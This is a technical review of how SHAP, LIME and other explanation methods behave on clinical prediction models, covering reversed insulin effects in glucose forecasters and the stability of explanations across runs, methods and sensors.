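|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Marginal | +240 | −210 |
| Model 2 | Marginal | 0 | +30 |
| Model 1 | Conditional | +15 | +15 |
| Model 2 | Conditional | +15 | +15 |

The marginal scores show that model 2 has the effect of insulin backwards. The conditional scores are identical because either input can be worked out from the other. Knowing the carbohydrate raises the expected prediction to 30 mg/dL above average, and adding the insulin then changes nothing. The same happens in the opposite order, so each input gets 30 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. Carbohydrate therefore gets half the credit in model 2, even though the model does not use it.

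Real patients do not dose this precisely. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional scores for a linear model with two inputs whose correlation is ρ, after rescaling both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

Here β₁ and β₂ are the model's coefficients. The first term is the marginal score, and the second is what the correlation adds. In model 1, if carbohydrate and insulin are the same number of standard deviations above average, insulin's score is −210 + 225ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, the score is −7.5 mg/dL instead of the marginal −210. The score turns positive when the correlation exceeds about 0.93, so conditional SHAP can make a model with the right physiology look as if it had the sign of insulin's effect reversed.

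### True to the model or true to the data

According to Sarpong and Commey, marginal SHAP measures how the prediction would change if someone forced an input to its baseline value, while conditional SHAP measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the input's value. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between them depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data.

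Two experiments compare marginal and conditional SHAP. In the first, a classifier predicted loan defaults, and each applicant's highest-ranked features were set to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, because conditional SHAP gave credit to features that the classifier barely used. The second was a regression on real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. A sparse linear regressor tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP spread the credit over the group and so recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP did.

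The gene experiment supports conditional SHAP for scientific discovery, though Chen and colleagues also found a simpler remedy, training a regressor that spreads its weights over correlated genes and then using marginal SHAP. Rozenfeld rejects conditional SHAP altogether. For two inputs, he shows that its scores are the average of those obtained by assuming that the first input drives the second and those obtained by assuming the reverse. In the insulin example, all 30 mg/dL is attributed to carbohydrate if meals are assumed to lead to insulin doses, and to insulin if doses are assumed to lead to meals. This objection is decisive if someone reads the scores as causes, but it matters less if they only want a list of genes to test in the laboratory.

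Both versions have drawbacks. Conditional SHAP can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and conditional SHAP also gave importance to body mass index, which was not an input. They point out that this can help detect a model that relies on a sensitive characteristic through substitutes. Crediting unused inputs does not help a developer who needs to know which input to fix. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that conditional scores are also much harder to estimate, because this requires modelling how all the inputs depend on one another.

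Marginal SHAP has to run the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. Rozenfeld's example is a driver's licence held by someone under 16. A glucose forecaster might receive a current reading of 250 mg/dL and, from the background data, a reading of 90 for five minutes earlier, although no patient's glucose rises that fast. As in a perturbation test, the model's output for such unfamiliar inputs can be arbitrary, and it still affects the scores.

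Insulin without food, by contrast, may be rare in the training records, but patients take insulin this way to correct a high reading. A developer who audits a model for dosing wants to know what the model predicts in this case, even though it has to extrapolate. Marginal SHAP is the better choice for this purpose.

It is also what the usual software computes. According to the SHAP library's documentation, KernelSHAP replaces a missing feature with values from the background data, whatever the other inputs are. The choice of background can reverse the sign of a score. If the background contains only meals, with an average dose of 6 units, then a 4-unit dose gets a score of −35 × (4 − 6) = +70 mg/dL in model 1. The score is positive because the dose is smaller than usual, although the model correctly treats insulin as lowering glucose. An auditor should therefore check whether the score falls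 as the dose rises, instead of looking only at its sign.

Another default could mislead users when a model's inputs include a long history of readings. Since version 0.47, the tool has selected only ten features unless the user changes the setting, so an insulin dose could get a score of zero because ten other inputs ranked higher.

### Two networks with nearly the same error

Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, found a reversed insulin effect in a real forecasting network. They trained two recurrent networks on six weeks of data from one woman with type 1 diabetes and tested them on her last ten days of data. One network received her glucose readings, insulin and carbohydrate directly. The other first passed insulin and carbohydrate through fixed filters that estimate how much of each is still active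 in the body. The filters were meant to separate the effects of insulin and food, which act at different speeds.

At 30 minutes, the root mean square error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily than the MAE, was 21.43 mg/dL for the network without filters and 21.67 mg/dL for the one with filters. At 60 minutes, the errors were 33.16 and 33.45 mg/dL. A developer choosing on accuracy alone would have picked the network without filters, although the difference was tiny.

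SHAP gave a different picture. In the network without filters, high insulin values mostly raised the predicted glucose at both horizons. In the network with filters, insulin mostly lowered it and carbohydrate mostly raised it. Prendin and colleagues then built each network into a simple program that suggests a corrective dose two hours after a meal if glucose is above 180 mg/dL. The program tries several doses and picks the one with the lowest cost:

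cost = (predicted glucose − 120)² + 10 × dose²

To estimate the effect of the suggested doses, they fitted a physiological simulator to eight-hour periods after meals and replayed each period with those doses. Only five periods met their conditions, which included no further food and no corrective insulin in the original record. The table gives the medians for the 30-minute networks. Time in range is the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

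| Program | Time in range | Corrective insulin (units) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original record) | 60.9% | n/a |
| Network without filters | 60.9% | 0 |
| Network with filters | 80.7% | 4.3 |

The network without filters never led to a suggested dose, as expected if it predicts that more insulin raises glucose. When the forecast is already above 120, any dose would then increase both terms of the cost function. None of the replayed periods included low glucose, so the reversed insulin effect did no harm beyond leaving high glucose untreated.

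The same rule could be dangerous when glucose is falling fast. Suppose the current reading is 190, and model 2 from the invented example forecasts 90 without a correction. Each unit of insulin raises its forecast by 5 mg/dL, so 4 units raise it to 110 and lower the cost from 900 to 260. The program would recommend insulin to a patient who is heading towards low glucose.

This is the best case for using SHAP to audit a model. SHAP found a fault in a regression model that its prediction error didn't reveal, and the fault changed the treatment. But the evidence comes from one patient and five periods, and Prendin and colleagues chose this patient because she recorded her meals and insulin more thoroughly than the other 11 people in the dataset. They also designed the two networks for the demonstration. The replay doesn't test SHAP independently of physiology, because the simulator assumes that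 insulin lowers glucose.

Prendin and colleagues do not report which SHAP algorithm or background data they used. They define SHAP with the conditional expectation, but their worked example for a linear model gives insulin the score β(i − average i), which is the marginal formula. The two agree only when the inputs are independent, and these inputs are correlated. The clear difference between the networks suggests that they used marginal SHAP, since strong correlation would have made the difference less clear under conditional SHAP.

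The unit of the scores is also unclear. For a dinner of about 90 g of carbohydrate with more than 5 units of insulin, carbohydrate scored 0.76 and insulin −0.27 in the network with filters. These values would be negligible in mg/dL, so the scores are probably in the rescaled units that the network was trained on. A doctor could use them to tell the direction of each effect but not its size.

A simpler test could have found the same fault. A developer can add 2 units to the insulin input, leave everything else alone and see whether the forecast goes down. The dosing program does nearly the same thing whenever it compares doses. But SHAP covers all the inputs at once, so the developer doesn't have to suspect insulin beforehand.

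### How common reversed insulin is

Two larger studies used direct tests of this kind instead of SHAP. In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) trained separate forecasting models for each of 25 people who used automated insulin pumps. Whenever glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, they added a 2-unit correction to the input, and the forecast passed if it fell or stayed the same. The table gives the median share of forecasts that passed and the median MAE at 30 minutes for the periods with complete insulin records.

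| Forecaster | MAE (mg/dL) | Expected direction after extra insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory network (LSTM) | 17.52 | 1% |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 15.81 | 11% |
| Transformer | 16.03 | 41% |
| Convolutional network | 16.23 | 71% |
| Convolutional network trained to agree with a physiological equation | 16.24 | 85% |
| Physiological equation alone | 18.89 | 100% |

The GRU had the lowest error but got the direction of insulin's effect wrong nearly nine times out of ten. The equation always got the direction right because its form allows no other result, but it had the highest error. A model can also pass the direction test when its predicted effect is small. In the convolutional network trained with the equation, a 2-unit correction lowered the one-hour forecast by a median of only 3.90 mg/dL.

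These results also cast doubt on the filters as a general remedy. All the networks received estimates of active insulin and carbohydrate similar to those in Prendin and colleagues' better network, though they also received the raw doses, and the LSTM still failed almost every time. By contrast, nearly every forecast rose when Zhang and colleagues added carbohydrate at low glucose, probably because people eat to treat low glucose without taking insulin, so the records contain examples of carbohydrate on its own.

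Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, studied the problem in a simulator, where they could run the same virtual patient twice with different insulin doses. They trained forecasters on ordinary simulated days and tested them on 20 new virtual patients. When the background (basal) insulin changed, five deep forecasters and a linear statistical model correctly predicted the direction of the effect after four hours in 4.7% to 9.5% of cases. For single boluses, the same six models were right in 47.8% to 85.7% of cases.

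The cause was probably that an automated pump delivers more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so high insulin tends to precede high glucose in the records. In the ordinary simulated days, each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with 65.5 mg/dL more glucose. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the insulin themselves, each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. The linear model was the worst of the six for basal insulin, which shows that a simple model can learn the same misleading association as a deep one.

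A model that predicts the direction of a bolus effect correctly can still recommend poor doses. The linear model predicted direction best of the six models (85.7%), but it picked the best available bolus in only 6.25% of episodes. A SHAP plot with the expected signs would not have revealed this weakness.

Together, the two studies show that reversed insulin effects are common and that average error does not detect them. How reliably SHAP would detect them is unknown, because nobody has compared SHAP scores with direct dose tests across many patients and networks.

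### Readings that predict one another

Correlation also arises within a single signal, because each glucose reading resembles the one before it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, from July 2026, argues that most attribution methods cannot handle this. Its proofs and simulations use two consecutive inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a forecast of the next value. In the first setting, x₂ equals δx₁ plus noise, and the paper compares two models:

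f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

The first model, f₁, ignores the earlier reading, x₁, so a good explanation should give x₁ zero attribution in f₁ and nonzero attribution in f₂. The proof uses the change in the expected prediction when only x₁ becomes known. For f₁ this change is βδ(x₁ − average x₁), which is usually not zero because an unusually high earlier reading makes a high current reading more likely. The paper concludes that methods such as SHAP do not distinguish this indirect link from the model's direct use of x₁.

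The calculation is correct, but it describes conditional SHAP. The paper calls its approach "marginal conditioning" because it conditions on one input at a time, while marginal SHAP does not condition on that input. The paper also claims in its proof sketch that both versions of SHAP give credit to x₁ in f₁, but its own simulation contradicts this for KernelSHAP. The proof then sets γ = −2βδ, which makes the scores for f₁ and f₂ equal only because the paper's score discards the sign.

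In the second setting, x₂ is exactly δx₁ in all the data, and the paper adds a third model:

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The bracket is zero for every input in the data, so f₃ and f₁ give the same predictions on this data. The table shows the average importance that several methods assigned to the earlier reading.

| Method | f₁ (ignores it) | f₂ (uses it) | f₃ (uses it only when the pattern breaks) |
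|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime, a version of SHAP for time series | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, which fills gaps with realistic values | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ShapTime fails on f₁, and FIT misses a real effect in f₂. The paper also counts the 0.20 for KernelSHAP and integrated gradients in f₃ as an error, because it requires the same explanation for any two models that agree on the data.

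This requirement is the opposite of what an audit needs. Models 1 and 2 in the insulin example agree on all the patient's meals, so they would also have to get the same explanation, and nobody could tell from it which model has the effect of insulin reversed. The score of 0.20 is a useful warning that f₃ will behave differently from f₁ if the usual relation between readings breaks down, for example because of a faulty sensor. The requirement makes more sense for someone who is studying the data and will never use the model outside it.

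The paper's other condition requires an input to get zero if it adds no information about the prediction once all the other inputs are known. This is a problem when inputs determine each other exactly. In the insulin example, carbohydrate and insulin dose can each be calculated from the other, so both would get zero and nothing would account for the 30 mg/dL.

### Why an attribution is not a treatment effect

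A treatment's effect is the difference between what happens to a patient with it and what would have happened to the same patient without it. An attribution, however, compares outputs of a model. Rozenfeld justifies marginal SHAP with the mathematics of interventions, but the intervention changes only the number that the software passes to the model, so setting the insulin input to zero does not change the amount of insulin in the patient's body.

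The model's behaviour could match physiology if the model had learned the true effect of insulin, but training rewards only accurate forecasts. Learning a reversed effect can even improve them. Patients often forget to record meals, and Prendin and colleagues mention one who logged 31 of at least 141 expected meals. A large bolus is then often the only sign that the patient has eaten, so a good forecaster should predict that glucose will rise after it. A positive score for insulin would be faithful to the model and useful for a high-glucose alarm, but using it to choose a dose would be a serious mistake.

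Attributions can also miss an effect that has already happened. Suppose a patient takes insulin at 13:00, and by 14:00 it has lowered glucose by 30 mg/dL. A model that forecasts glucose at 14:30 has the lower 14:00 reading as an input, so that reading gets most of the attribution. The insulin may get a score close to zero, although it caused the fall.

A score with the expected sign does not prove that the effect is correct either. Exercise lowers glucose and makes insulin work better. If a patient usually eats before exercise and the model has no record of the exercise, it may link carbohydrate to a smaller rise in glucose or even a fall. Prendin and colleagues give a similar example and state that SHAP should not be used to find causes. They recommend combining it with physiological knowledge, which works for insulin because the direction of its effect is well known. For an unfamiliar feature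 of a pulse wave, there may be no such knowledge to compare the score with.

In the SHAP library's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against assuming that tools such as SHAP identify what decision makers should change to get a better outcome (*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*). To estimate the effect of changing a dose, researchers need doses that vary for reasons unrelated to the patient's glucose, as in a randomised trial, or a defensible model of why each dose was given.

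Writing the insulin effect into the model as a named parameter helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues' physiological equation has one coefficient for how strongly insulin lowers glucose and another for the level to which glucose tends to return. When they refitted the equation to resampled days, the estimated return level was stable for everyone, but the insulin coefficient was stable in only 72% of the fits with complete insulin records. Patients' rankings on the insulin coefficient also correlated only weakly (0.38) between two periods of the same recordings. Meals and insulin occur together so often that the data cannot always determine this coefficient's value.

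## Stability of explanations across runs, methods and recording conditions

An explanation map may highlight the upstroke of a pulse one day and the dicrotic notch the next. Whether this difference indicates a problem depends on what changed in between. Someone may have rerun the same software, retrained the network, or moved the sensor from the finger to the wrist.

| What changed | What a different explanation means |
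|---|---|
| The explainer's random samples | A fault of the explainer, since the model and the recording are the same |
| Slight noise in the recording | A property of the model if its response really changed, otherwise a fault of the explainer |
| The training run | A property of the models, if each map is faithful to its own network |
| The explanation method | Often correct, because many methods measure different things |
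| The dataset or sensor | Often correct, because the signals contain different information |

### Measuring the change

One measure is the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of scores for recording x, and the maximum is over slightly altered recordings x′. Software can try only some of these, so it may miss the worst case. The ratio also requires an explainer that gives the same scores each time it runs on the same recording. Otherwise, the numerator stays above zero however similar the two recordings are, and the ratio grows without limit as the difference between them shrinks.

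*OpenXAI* (2022) compared explanations of a logistic regression that classifies heart disease risk. On a logarithmic scale of relative change, where lower is more stable, integrated gradients scored 0.43, LIME 8.95, SHAP 9.64 and random attributions 11.76. A logistic regression responds smoothly to its inputs, so most of the instability of LIME and SHAP probably came from their sampling.

Another measure, Spearman's rank correlation, compares the order of the features:

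ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and n is the number of features. Suppose an explainer ranks five segments of a pulse 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four segments have moved by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This sounds reassuring, but a doctor who asks for the most important segment gets a different answer each time.

Such a change can show up in the Jaccard similarity of the top features, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the example, the similarity is 0 for the top segment, 1 for the top two and 0.6 for the top four, so it depends on the length of the list. Neither measure accounts for the size of the contributions, so a trivial swap between segments that contribute 5.1 and 5.0 mmHg can count as much as an important one between segments that contribute 9 and 2 mmHg.

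The choice of measure can also change which model looks most stable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs. A linear classifier had the highest rank correlation (0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree-based classifiers). But the tree-based classifiers had the most stable top five, with overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76. Their rankings varied mainly among the many features that hardly mattered. A small neural network had a top-five overlap of 0.38, which corresponds to two or three shared features.

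### Running the explainer again

LIME draws new altered inputs each time it runs, so *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it unstable by design. KernelSHAP gives repeatable scores when it can try every set of features, but it samples sets at random once their number exceeds a limit on predictions, according to *To trust or not to trust an explanation*. With a limit of 2,048, random sampling starts at twelve features. A blood pressure regressor with ten pulse features would therefore get the same scores every time, while scores for 20 segments of the waveform would vary between runs.

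*To trust or not to trust an explanation* proposes measuring stability by explaining one input many times and averaging how much the sets of features with nonzero scores overlap. This measure ignores the size and sign of each score, so a feature whose score jumps between +1 and −6 mmHg would count as stable.

Two approximations of the same Shapley values gave different rankings for the heart rate regressor of Shaik and colleagues, probably because of sampling error. On general regression datasets, *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) found LIME less stable than SHAP. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, argue that LIME's instability makes it poorly suited to high-stakes decisions, where regulators expect reproducible results.

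Taking more samples reduces the variation between runs. If a segment's score has a standard deviation of 2 mmHg between runs of 1,000 predictions, runs of 16,000 predictions should bring it down to about 0.5 mmHg, because random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Fixing the random seed makes the runs agree but repeats the same error each time.

### Adding a little noise

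A model might estimate blood pressure once from the pulse's timing and once from its amplitude, then output the higher estimate. If the estimates are 131.0 and 130.9 mmHg, timing determines the prediction. If noise then lowers the timing estimate by 0.2 mmHg, the model outputs the amplitude estimate instead. The prediction changes by only 0.1 mmHg, but a faithful gradient map shifts all its attribution from timing to amplitude. This jump comes from the model itself, so an explainer that smoothed it out would be less faithful.

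In *Explainability in action*, adding a little random noise to a diabetes classifier's inputs changed LIME's explanation considerably but did not change the predicted class. The noise may still have changed the predicted probability, and LIME's own sampling may have contributed to the change in explanation. Across the study's healthcare datasets, SHAP was generally less sensitive to noise than LIME.

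Such comparisons are easier with a regressor because its output shows small changes in the prediction directly. Converting that output to a probability of exceeding a threshold removes this advantage. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* found that explanations of such probabilities were particularly sensitive, because a small change in the predicted value near the threshold can cause a much larger change in the probability. For a patient with a predicted systolic pressure of 139 mmHg, which is near the threshold for hypertension, the explanation of the hypertension risk could therefore be erratic even if the explanation of the pressure is stable.

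*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) tested adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately misleading inputs. The resulting saliency maps were usually more stable under input noise, but they could change more under alterations that left the prediction the same.

Yi and colleagues call the leading features of their blood pressure regressor consistent because they recur in the explanations of three example recordings. This does not test stability, because different recordings may need different explanations. A stability test would add noise to one recording and check whether its explanation changes.

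### Colouring the ECG

*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* tests whether how software draws an ECG affects the explanations of a network's classifications. The researchers trained two identical networks to classify images of single heartbeats by their risk of a dangerous rhythm disturbance. One network received a plain trace, and the other received the same trace with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a clinical risk chart.

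The networks were trained on ECGs from 22 healthy volunteers, and the explanations were tested on 125 at-risk beats from 17 people with epilepsy. Stability measures how similar an explanation map remains after small changes to the image, with 1 meaning identical. Faithfulness measures how much the predicted risk falls when the highlighted regions are masked. The table gives medians for six of the eight methods.

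| Method | Stability, colour | Stability, plain | Faithfulness, colour | Faithfulness, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.985 | 0.800 | 0.617 | −0.116 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.739 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.014 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.704 | 0.525 | 0.626 | 0.023 |
| Occlusion | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.818 | −0.630 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.517 | −0.190 |

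Colour appears to improve both properties, but the two networks' faithfulness scores can't be compared fairly, because masking can lower a predicted risk of 0.9 far more than one of 0.05. The colour network recognised 85 of the 125 at-risk beats, while the plain network recognised only 23. Within the colour network, faithfulness was strongly correlated with predicted risk (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96).

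The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly. The stability gain remained for six of seven methods, but the faithfulness gain did not. The plain network did better on faithfulness with integrated gradients, gradient saliency and one other method.

Because the explanation methods were the same for both networks, the gain in stability must come from the networks and their inputs. The colours follow the same chart that defines the at-risk label, so they partly reveal the label. That obvious cue, rather than colour in general, may make the maps more stable. The researchers trained each network only once, so a second training run might produce a different difference in stability. A follow-up visit gave nearly the same results, but mostly in the same people.

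### Retraining the network

Training a neural network starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) retrained classifiers with a different random seed, a different order of the training data or different dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). SHAP and integrated gradients gave very inconsistent explanations for the deep networks but highly consistent ones for support vector machines, a simpler type of model.

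*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two deep classifiers can assign the same label to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. The proof does not carry over fully to regressors, because two regressors that give exactly the same output throughout a region of possible inputs must also have equal gradients there. But if their predictions are only nearly equal, their gradients can still differ widely. For example, adding 0.5 × sin(100x) mmHg to a model's prediction changes the prediction by at most 0.5 mmHg, but changes its gradient by up to 50 mmHg per unit of x.

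Retraining does not always change explanation maps much. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) examined networks that rate how authentic an image looks, which is a regression task. Across ten seeds of the same architecture, LIME's pixel scores correlated at about 0.85, and Grad-CAM's maps were also consistent.

Correlated inputs are a common cause of unstable rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset and counted how often pairs of features swapped places in the SHAP ranking.

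| Features | Correlation | Pairs of models that disagree on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

If the order of two nearly identical features were random, two models would disagree about it half the time. Each ranking was still faithful to its own model, because a model can use either feature. Publishing one model's ranking as a finding about tumours would be a mistake.

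The importance ranking of blood pressure features can also change from one model to another. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) used SHAP to rank the inputs of an ensemble that predicts heart disease risk. Systolic and diastolic pressure were the top two predictors in one member of the ensemble and near the bottom in others. Yi and colleagues suggest that some of their pulse features scored low because they duplicate others. If so, retraining their regressor might well reverse parts of the ranking.

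A developer can repeat the whole analysis to check whether the same features are selected each time. *Using Machine Learning to Investigate Predictors of Fasting Blood Glucose* (2026) describes such a check for a glucose regressor, with ten random seeds and a new division of the participants for each. Because the seed and the division change together, the check cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of having different people in the training data.

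### Similar accuracy, different reasons

Prendin and colleagues found opposite insulin effects in two glucose regressors with nearly the same error. In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in classifiers. They trained four models on intensive care records to predict in-hospital death. The areas under the curve were 0.871 for a random forest, 0.863 for adaptive boosting, 0.855 for logistic regression and 0.816 for naive Bayes.

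SHAP gave broadly similar feature rankings across the four models. Level of consciousness came first in three of them, and age ranked highly in all four. However, the direction of a feature's effect could differ between models. For one patient with a temperature of 40.6 °C, SHAP ranked the fever as the second-strongest reason to expect survival in the random forest and the logistic regression, but as the strongest reason to expect death in naive Bayes. A rank correlation of average absolute scores would miss this contradiction because it ignores signs.

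Much of the difference comes from the models. Logistic regression assigns each feature a straight-line effect, so it cannot learn that very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. Naive Bayes did learn this, although it was the least accurate model. Some of the difference may come from how Stenwig and colleagues calculated the SHAP values. They used exact calculations for the tree models, assumed correlated features for logistic regression and used sampling for naive Bayes.

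### When methods disagree

Researchers use the term "disagreement problem" when different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Disagreement is a fault only if the methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity, as KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling are. Occlusion and SHAP divide shared effects differently, so they can disagree without either being wrong.

Disagreement also affects claims about stability. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three chest X-ray classifiers before and after the last stage of their training. They used two methods related to Grad-CAM and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped in 2,430 images that all three classifiers labeled correctly at both points.

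| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 looks most stable with Grad-CAM++. A manufacturer could therefore report whichever method makes its product look most stable. Elangovan and Ting recommend that regulatory submissions name the explanation method and that researchers test general claims about stability with several methods. However, their data do not show that a high overlap is good, because the networks became more accurate during the last stage of training and a faithful map may have had to change.

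Khokhar, Gravino and Palomba (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Short-Term Glycemic Risk Prediction Using an Anchor-Based Comparative Framework*, report stable explanations for one of three classifiers that predict high and low glucose. They tested this network with a protocol for attribution over time, while the explanations of the other two behaved in ways specific to their designs. The result therefore does not establish that this network is inherently easier to explain.

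Agreement between methods can also mislead, because methods can share a bias. In the ECG comparison by Wagner and colleagues, three of the four methods favoured the R peak when the network was measuring other waves, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong wave. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) averages the rank correlations between all pairs of methods and treats a high average as a sign of robust conclusions. It recommends faithfulness tests when methods disagree, but these tests seem just as necessary when methods agree.

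### Another dataset or sensor

A change of sensor should sometimes change the explanation. If the dicrotic notch is visible at the finger but missing at the wrist, a good wrist model has to use other features, so an unchanged attribution map would be suspicious.

Explanations can also agree across datasets. In *In-Hospital Stroke Risk-State Classification from PPG-Derived Hemodynamic Features* (2026), the relative timing of the systolic peak was the most important feature in two hospital datasets. This agreement makes it less likely that the result reflects a peculiarity of one hospital, but the classifier could still depend on something both datasets share, such as the way the software measures the peak. The study does not treat the feature as specific to stroke.

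*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* reports that a regressor's explanations changed with the lighting, and that one explanation method failed the faithfulness test in dim light. But each lighting condition had its own network, trained with a single seed, so the effect of lighting is hard to separate from chance in training. Retraining with other seeds under the same light would show how much of the change is due to chance.

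### Testing the model with realistic signals

An explanation may also change because the prediction itself is unstable. Ceylan, Tabin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMorph*, offer a way to test this for regressors. They trained networks to predict heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation from 32-second PPG recordings of 53 patients, then generated hundreds of realistic variants of each test recording. The method works like breeding:

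1. It starts with 100 smoothed recordings from the training data.
2. It scores each one on how well it preserves properties of the test recording (such as amplitude, main frequency and steepness), how free it is of sudden jumps, and how close the network's prediction is to the true value.
3. It combines pieces of the better candidates, with gradual transitions between them, and blends in pieces of other training recordings.
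4. After 50 generations, it keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three criteria.

Ceylan and colleagues call the results counterfactuals, but the target prediction is the patient's true value, plus or minus 5 units. The variants therefore show which other pulses would give a roughly correct prediction, not what would change that prediction. One of the preserved properties, the share of time the signal spends above its own 60th percentile, also has no effect because it is about 40% for any signal.

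The heart rate comparison covers two kinds of uncertainty. Ensemble uncertainty is the spread of predictions from 20 networks, each trained on a different resampling of the training data. Counterfactual uncertainty is the spread of predictions over the generated variants. The table gives the average width of the 95% intervals in beats per minute.

| True heart rate | Test recordings | Ensemble | Counterfactuals |
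|---|---|---|---|
| 55–65 | 125 | 2.82 | 2.53 |
| 65–75 | 191 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| 75–85 | 763 | 1.77 | 2.50 |
| 85–95 | 733 | 1.72 | 2.88 |
| 95–105 | 284 | 2.48 | 3.14 |
| 105–115 | 150 | 13.17 | 4.91 |
| 115–125 | 103 | 2.13 | 4.06 |
| 125–135 | 47 | 2.46 | 3.88 |

The rank correlation between the two across the eight groups is only about 0.45, although Ceylan and colleagues conclude that they closely track each other. Both peak at 105–115 beats per minute, where the training data are sparse, but the counterfactuals greatly understate the peak. The most likely reason is the target range. Variants that meet it have predictions within 5 beats of the true value, so their spread cannot exceed 10 beats.

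The target range also makes the method less suitable for testing stability. It favours variants on which the network predicts well, so an unstable network could look more stable than it is. Generating the variants without using the network's predictions would be a fairer test.

With such variants, a developer could separate an unstable model from an unstable explainer. The developer would first run the explainer several times on the original recording. If the map changes, the sampling is the cause. If it doesn't, the developer can compare predictions and maps across the variants. When both change, the map may accurately reflect an unstable model. When only the map changes, the explainer may be exaggerating small differences, or the model may be switching between features that give the same answer, as in the example with timing and amplitude. Masking those features in each variant can help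 distinguish these two possibilities.

Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of predictions on ECGs in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*. They compressed heartbeats and rebuilt them with a typical error of only 0.006 mV. Their networks predicted age (a regression task), sex and the risk of death. Predictions from original and rebuilt beats correlated at 0.85 for networks trained on the original beats and at 0.98 for networks trained on rebuilt beats. An explainer applied to the less stable networks could give different maps for two nearly identical beats, and both maps could be correct. The change in prediction might even be justified, since rebuilding removes fine details such as pacemaker spikes.

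### A map that never changes

A map that gives every recording the same scores is perfectly stable, with a change per unit of input of 0 and a rank correlation and overlap of 1, but it explains nothing. Grad-CAM came close to this in the colour-encoding study, with a stability of 0.999 and a faithfulness of 0.003.

Less stable explanation methods can be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on simple classifiers whose correct explanations can be calculated. LIME appeared to be the least stable but gave the most accurate explanations.

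A stability test therefore needs to be paired with one that changes something important. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, extend the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. They randomise the layers of an image classifier one at a time and require the saliency map to change. A constant map fails, but a map that barely responds to the network can still pass, because a similarity just below 0.99 counts as a change.

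## Whether limited interpretability keeps deep models out of the clinic

Many papers on clinical regressors justify their post-hoc explanations by arguing that better explanations will bring deep models into the clinic. On this view, clinicians will not, or at least should not, act on numbers they cannot understand. Deep models produce such numbers, and post-hoc explanations make them understandable.

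Surveys, experiments and actual use can show whether clinicians refuse opaque models, but not whether they should. That is a question about good practice, and the answer could be yes even if every hospital used such models daily. The argument is also vague about what it means to understand a model. A doctor may not know how a device computes its output but still know how large its errors are and when they occur, and for many instruments that is enough.

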